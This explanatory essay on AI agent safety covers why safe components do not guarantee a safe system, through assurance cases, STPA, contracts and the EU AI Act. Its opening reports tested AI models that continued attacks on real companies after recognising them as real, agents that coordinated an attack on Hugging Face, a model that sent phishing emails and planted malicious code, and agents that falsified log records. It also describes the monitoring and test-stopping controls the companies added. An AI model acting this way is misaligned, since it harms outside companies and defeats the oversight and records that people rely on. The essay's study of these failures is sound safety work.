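A closed connection would have kept all six of Anthropic's runs from reaching real companies, so the faulty boundary was a larger part of the cause here than in the Hugging Face attack. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment* (whether a model acts as its developers intend). It partly revised this view in August. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company as adding two alignment problems: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

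The revised view fits the evidence better. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after recognising that its target was real. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to the project's developers, according to The Record. The institute found no resulting harm. A misconfigured connection can't explain what the model did, because the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

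Irregular argues that the break-in at the company with the matching name reveals little about any particular model, because most leading models could easily have broken into such a poorly protected website. That is reasonable as a point about ability, but it doesn't explain why a model kept going after identifying the target as real.

Anthropic's newest model was the only one of the three that stopped. This is only weak evidence that newer models behave better because, as Anthropic cautions, the incidents weren't a controlled comparison and each model faced a different scenario.

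### What the companies changed

The table sorts the main changes by whether they affect the model, the boundary or the oversight of the whole test. Some were still plans when the companies announced them.

| Company | Model | Boundary | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More training against unauthorised actions and risky contact between agents | Removed the shared service from its test environment and added separate layers of network control | Software that monitors agents' reasoning, and clearer rules on who can stop a test |
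| Anthropic | More alignment training, and fewer training tasks that reward bad behaviour | Blocked most outgoing internet traffic by default | Software that stops a test if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, and new rules for outside testers |
| Irregular | – | Disabled the affected test and planned repeated checks of fictional names | A clearer process for agreeing each test's setup and assumptions with customers |

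Agreeing on the setup in advance would most directly address the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic introduced its new rules for outside testers as it prepared to resume testing. Irregular's plans are harder to judge because, as Woodward notes, they don't include dates or the names of people responsible for carrying them out.

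OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, this claim concerns an event the company had already studied. An earlier alert might not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this new default could matter more than the faster warning. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's report, the company was still working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

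Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, although every case it found was a small experiment. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two findings may concern different attempts, because METR studied the July test while OpenAI also reviewed earlier training.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution, so it can see what a model does when the test is faulty. A model that behaves well alone in this test could still behave differently on a message board where hundreds of other agents ask it to join an attack.

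## From tested parts to a safe whole

If every part of a bicycle is steel, the whole bicycle is steel. Being steel is a *compositional property*, one that the whole must have if every part has it. Weighing less than a kilogram isn't compositional, because many light parts can make a heavy bicycle, but engineers can still predict the bicycle's weight by adding up the weights of its parts. Safety isn't compositional either, and there is usually no simple rule for calculating it from the parts.

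To show that its AI system is safe, a company therefore needs an *assurance case*. Richard and colleagues divide this into claims about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. They think the argument is the weakest of the three for AI agents. A company can run every required test and still have no good reason to expect the system to behave the same way in use.

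### Can safe parts guarantee a safe AI?

In *Interpretability/Tool-ness/Alignment/Corrigibility are not Composable*, the AI researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that several properties people want from AI don't carry over from parts to wholes. He understands transistors, knows how to wire them into a computer and can write the code that trains a neural network, but he doesn't really understand what happens inside the trained network. Similarly, transistors are tools with no goals, yet someone can build an AI agent with goals out of them, if such an agent is possible at all.

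He makes the same argument about alignment and *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A person could watch every logic gate running a malicious program and never see one do anything wrong. Some researchers propose making AI safe by splitting a problem into many small pieces that people can supervise. No one suggests pieces as small as logic gates, but the more pieces there are, the more safety depends on how they combine.

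Wentworth allows one exception, for agents that are aligned and capable enough to predict one another's behaviour. Each can then work out which of its own actions will make the whole group behave well. People in large organisations usually can't do this, because nobody understands the whole organisation. The agents' aims matter too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated well, which made them more dangerous.

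The transistor example shows that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but not how often they do. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Leo Gao suggested that the risk depends on the number of parts and the quality of their interfaces. A single aligned component is trivially an aligned system, and even a large network may be fairly safe if its parts have few unexpected interactions. Gao added that people who are optimistic about dividing problems among many helpers tend to think language is a good interface. Wentworth called this a good description of his view, but thought natural language was obviously "leaky and lossy". The loan-assessment agents that read "slightly elevated but acceptable" as a warning support him on that point.

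### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for nanotechnology, argued for building advanced AI from limited parts in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He imagined a large collection of AI services, each doing a particular task with limited time and resources. One service might propose designs for a bridge, others might look for flaws, and people would choose the final design. Some services would help develop new ones. Together they could do as much as a single, extremely capable agent, but none of them would need broad, long-term goals.

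This would give people many places to inspect the work and stop it, and would let developers test most services on a narrow range of tasks. But Wentworth's argument about tools applies here too, because services without long-term goals could together behave like an agent that has them. Competition is another problem, because handing work between services takes effort and companies may prefer a single agent if it is faster or cheaper.

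The attack on Hugging Face is a warning about Drexler's approach, but not a direct test of it, because his services would have much less freedom than OpenAI's agents had. Those agents worked together despite having separate tasks, so developers have to limit both each service's task and how the services can affect one another.

### Two safe agents and a forbidden result

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Each agent has a set of *capabilities*, the things it can do, and rules specify which capabilities unlock others. A set of capabilities is safe if the rules never lead from it to a forbidden capability.

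Suppose a hospital has one agent that can read patient records and another that can email people outside the hospital. The forbidden capability is leaking patient data, and the only rule is

read records + send outside email → leak patient data.

The first agent can't send anything outside, and the second has no records to send. Each is safe alone, but together they have everything the rule requires.

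The proof needs only these three capabilities and one rule. Spera calls the proof intentionally minimal and acknowledges that computer scientists have long known about similar effects. The theorem depends on the rule requiring two capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, the two agents together could reach a forbidden capability only if one of them could reach it alone.

The same framework can check the whole team when the rules are known:

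1. List every capability that any agent in the team has.
2. Find a rule whose requirements are all on the list, and add its result.
3. Repeat until no rule adds anything new.
4. The team is unsafe if the list contains a forbidden capability.

This is fast. With 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with up to four requirements each, an efficient version needs roughly 1,000 + 5,000 × 4 = 21,000 basic steps.

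Spera's method can quickly determine whether a set of capabilities is *minimally unsafe*, meaning that it is unsafe but becomes safe if any one capability is removed. The method checks the full set, then checks it again without each capability in turn, although Spera claims that no fast method is known for this problem. Listing every minimally unsafe set can take much longer, but a developer who wants to check one team doesn't need that list. If a forbidden capability requires 20 others and there are two ways to obtain each, there are at least 2^20 such sets, or more than a million.

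Finding the rules is harder than applying them. OpenAI's engineers would have had to know that agents could turn a software-installation service into a message board. The method also ignores probability, so it treats an agent that leaks data once in a million attempts the same as one that leaks it every time.

Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities together. This suggests such combinations are common, but not that they are often dangerous. He works for a software company and has a provisional patent on the method, so he has a commercial interest in the result.

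*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a related argument against certifying agents one by one. Suppose agents A1 and B1 each know half of one secret code, and A2 and B2 each know half of another. A1 can safely work with B2, and A2 with B1, so an approved list that allows every safe pair has to include all four agents. But then it also allows A1 to work with B1, and together they know a complete code. A regulator could ban both B agents, but that would rule out the harmless pairs too. Approving pairs instead of individual agents would solve this problem, but it would fail if a code were split among three agents.

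### Contracts between parts

Engineers can sometimes draw a reliable conclusion about the whole by giving each part an *assume–guarantee contract*, which states what must be true of the part's surroundings and what the part then guarantees. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds up to a limit set by another service. The table adds a contract for that service.

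| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Policy service | The order number is genuine | The refund limit is no more than the customer paid |
| Refund agent | The limit is no more than the customer paid | The refund is no more than the limit |

The service guarantees exactly what the agent assumes. If both contracts hold and the order number is genuine, no refund can be larger than the original payment.

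Suppose a customer who paid £80 opens two chats about the same order and receives £80 in each. Both parts satisfy their contracts, but the shop has lost £80 because of the designer's unstated assumption that each order would have only one refund. The service could subtract earlier refunds from the limit. But both chats might check the limit before either pays, so the service would also have to reserve the money as soon as it approves a refund.

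Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount a real case of an unstated assumption, first reported by ABC News in Australia. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The gym's booking software didn't check whether the person cancelling a reservation owned it. The agent tested this weakness by removing the person at the front of the list, which moved its user up to third. The user told it to reverse the change, but it couldn't restore the reservation. The ordinary booking page didn't let customers cancel other people's reservations, so the weakness had probably mattered less when they used only the page.

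Other companies' software can also conceal unstated assumptions. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a program that connects to one server, which forwards its requests to a second server without disclosing this. If the second server returns malicious text and the first doesn't check it, the text reaches the program. The program's developers may have vetted the first server carefully without knowing that they also relied on the second.

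Contracts are harder to write for a language model, because no test can show that it will always stay within a refund limit. A developer can put a small program between the model and the payment system to reject any refund above the limit. The guarantee then depends on the program, which is much easier to check than the model. This works for an amount of money, but not for a vague requirement such as "give refunds only to customers who deserve them".

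Another approach is to require an agent to keep its contract with at least a stated probability. If five agents each keep theirs in 99% of cases, the chance that at least one fails is no more than 5 × 1% = 5%, even if their failures are related. But the 99% figure applies only to the kind of inputs the testers used. In a team, each agent receives text from the others, and it may fail much more often on those inputs.

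### A hazard analysis of a calendar agent

STPA, Leveson's hazard-analysis method, starts from the harm engineers want to prevent and works back to the actions that could cause it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent can read events, change them and send emails.

In one example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. It clashes with a work meeting with Bob, so the agent asks whether to move the meeting to three o'clock. The user agrees, and the agent emails Bob and mentions the appointment. The calendar and email tools have worked correctly, but the user has approved only the new time and never agreed to the email.

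A standard STPA has four steps, and for this agent they could go as follows:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The user could lose privacy, and colleagues could miss a meeting. One hazard is an email that contains private information.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The user controls the agent by giving and refusing approval. The agent controls the calendar and email tools. Each of them needs feedback: the user sees the agent's questions, and the agent receives results from its tools.
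3. **List the unsafe actions.** Engineers consider four ways in which each action could cause a hazard. The table does this for sending an email.
4. **Look for causes.** Engineers ask why each unsafe action might happen, including what the person or software in control might wrongly believe.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does it when it shouldn't | It tells Bob about the appointment | It has read all the events, and the user never sees the email |
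| The agent doesn't do it when it should | It moves the meeting without telling Bob | The email tool fails without reporting an error |
| The agent does it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It tells Bob the new time before the user agrees | It treats an earlier approval as permission for this change |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | It emails two of the five people at a meeting | It reaches a limit on the number of steps |

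The engineers would repeat this for the user's approval. One unsafe action is approving a change without knowing that it will also send an email. Adding a second approval for every email would help only if the user kept reading the requests. Richard and colleagues point out that people approve more requests both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit, so a high approval rate doesn't show whether anyone is checking. They recommend recording how often people refuse and why. A company could also occasionally ask the user to approve an email that plainly reveals something private, with sending blocked, to see whether the user notices.

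Doshi and colleagues turned their analysis into rules that software could enforce before the agent uses a tool. An email must not contain anything private to people other than its recipient, and after every change to a meeting, the agent must immediately send each attendee one email. The software can also ask the user to approve uncertain cases while letting routine ones through. A simpler rule would ban emails after the agent has read the calendar. This would prevent the leak, but the agent usually has to read the calendar to find a conflict, so it could hardly ever email anyone about a change.

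They tested the rules on a mathematical model of the agent and its tools. A program that searches through possible sequences of actions quickly found leaks when the agent had no rules. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. The search covered only sequences up to a certain length, and it relied on correct labels for private information. If the calendar labels the medical appointment as public, the rule won't protect it.

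STPA takes a lot of work. An agent with 20 possible actions needs at least 80 entries in the table, often with several causes each. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls the method rigorous but labour-intensive. It applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help with safety analyses, and finds hazards such as the tool emailing a report with unresolved errors. Doshi and colleagues don't report how long their analysis took or compare it with another method. Their example shows that STPA can reveal a problem that tests of the separate tools miss, but not whether it finds enough such problems to justify the work.

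### Mapping the parts and testing them in stages

Engineers can use a *design structure matrix* to see which parts they need to test together. They list the parts as both the rows and the columns of a table, then mark each cell where the row's part depends on the column's part. Here is one for the calendar agent with Doshi and colleagues' rules.

| | Calendar | Agent | Approval screen | Rule checker | Email tool |
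|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calendar** | – | × | | | |
| **Agent** | × | – | × | | |
| **Approval screen** | | × | – | | |
| **Rule checker** | × | × | | – | |
| **Email tool** | | | | × | – |

The calendar, agent and approval screen form a loop. The agent reads events, asks the user for approval and changes the events it will read next time, so engineers need to test these three parts together. They can then add the rule checker and finally the email tool.

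The matrix also shows that the rule checker receives nothing from the approval screen, so it can't detect when the user has agreed to share a private detail. The designers would have to connect the two or block every email that contains such a detail.

A table for five parts has 20 possible dependencies to consider, while one for 50 parts has 2,450. A cell may also be empty only because nobody thought of the connection. The software-installation service in OpenAI's test would have appeared in such a table, but probably without a mark showing that one agent could use it to influence another.

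In *staged integration testing*, engineers join separate parts into larger and larger groups, and at each stage they test mainly what the new connections add. According to Richard and colleagues, this saves work only if each part behaves roughly as it did in its own tests and engineers know how the parts interact. Both conditions hold less well for teams of agents, because the agents write their messages to one another as they work, so testers can't examine those messages in advance as they could a fixed data format.

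Engineers can at least test different combinations of settings. A system with ten on–off settings has 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every combination of any two settings. Such tests can find software changes that were approved separately but fail together, a problem that *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes in the software surrounding AI models. They may miss a fault that appears only when three settings have particular values, because three on–off settings have eight combinations and six tests can't cover them all. The method works well if most faults involve only a few settings, but Richard and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed this for teams of agents.

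Testing the whole team is expensive too, because its results vary from one run to the next. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than this normal variation. A developer would need about 1,560 runs of each version, for example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 55%. Deliberate attacks on the assembled system can reveal large problems sooner. Richard and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker got harmful results far more often by combining two apparently safe models than by attacking either one alone.

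### Which component tests still help

Component tests remain useful for AI agents if developers don't expect too much from them. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers and identified several established methods that still work within limits. The table applies them to the calendar agent.

| Method | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
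| Component test | The email tool sends the right text to the right address | Whether the agent should have sent that text |
| Interface test | The calendar rejects an event without a date | Whether a correctly formatted change makes sense |
| Hazard analysis of one tool | How a single email could cause harm | Harm that builds up over several steps |
| Deliberately introducing a fault | The agent notices when the calendar stops responding | Faults that nobody thought to introduce |
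| Change control | Which tests to repeat after a model update | Changes in behaviour caused by the agent's own memory |

The problem in the last row particularly affects agents that remember earlier work. Engineers normally retest software when it changes, but an agent's stored notes can change its behaviour even if the software stays the same. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest giving test results an expiry date or stating in advance what would make them invalid.

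Much of the research is also far from normal use. Of the 262 papers, 175 tested systems in simulated environments and only 54 in real ones. In 190 papers, no human took part in the system's work, so the literature offers little evidence about whether a person who approves an agent's actions will catch its mistakes. One reviewer selected the papers, and the review didn't assess their quality, so these numbers show what researchers have studied but not how well.

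Assurance can still build up in layers. Lu and Bengio explain that engineers can first check a model as a system in itself, then treat the model and its safeguards as one part of a larger system without examining every detail again. But at each level, engineers need new evidence about the connections they have added, such as the calendar agent's access to email.

### The safety-science critique

Kroll and colleagues think AI developers put too much of their effort into components, through alignment training, benchmarks, filters and attacking a model to find its weaknesses. This work may be necessary, but it doesn't establish that a product will be safe in real use. Treating a large model as a single component doesn't avoid the problem, since it only hides the many data sources and human decisions that went into the model.

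Kroll and colleagues also criticise estimates of risk that multiply together the small failure probabilities of components. Such estimates can give organisations a false sense of control, especially when the probabilities come from the manufacturers. Kroll and colleagues would rather remove a hazard from the design than add another safeguard. For example, a calendar agent that never receives the titles of private appointments can't reveal them in an email. They also want companies to give senior staff responsibility for safety and to reward people who persistently look for problems.

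One example is a model that American health organisations used to select patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's treatment to estimate how ill the patient was. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but hadn't recognised this problem.

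The example shows why developers need to understand the society in which people will use a model. But it is weaker evidence against component tests, because the developers needed a better measure more than a larger test. A component test that compared the model's scores with patients' actual illnesses could have revealed the error.

Kroll and colleagues are also too quick to group alignment with ordinary improvements to performance. Alignment affected the harm in Anthropic's tests, where one model stopped after recognising that its target was real and another continued. Lu and Bengio's approach of combining safer models with independent controls fits these incidents better than relying on either alone.

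### Who is responsible under EU law?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also distinguishes between parts and wholes. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model becomes an AI system only when a company adds other components, such as a user interface. Different organisations then have different duties.

| Organisation | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it. For the most powerful models, also evaluate and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
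| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks throughout the system's life, test it, make it keep records and design it so that people can oversee it |
| Organisation that uses a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it |

Software that ranks job applicants is usually classed as high-risk, while an ordinary calendar agent usually isn't. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, a company that builds a recruitment tool on another firm's language model will be responsible for the finished tool, whatever tests the model has passed.

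The Act also includes rules meant to connect the two sets of duties. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will receive, with an exception for some open-source components. The provider must also document how the system interacts with other software, including other AI systems, and design the system so that its overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

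Dividing responsibility this way could prevent some of the confusion that arose between Anthropic and Irregular, but it depends on the model's provider knowing what to tell its customers. A provider that has never tested its model with a particular set of tools can't describe how the combination will behave.

The division is less clear when systems from different companies meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may agree on shared rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The further a company is from the first situation, the less it can do alone to prevent a failure.

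Suppose an employer's AI recruitment agent exchanges messages with an agent that an applicant uses to write applications. The recruitment agent's provider has to consider risks it can reasonably foresee, which might include such exchanges. But the Act doesn't make any company the provider of the two agents together, so both providers could meet their obligations without anyone having tested the agents together.
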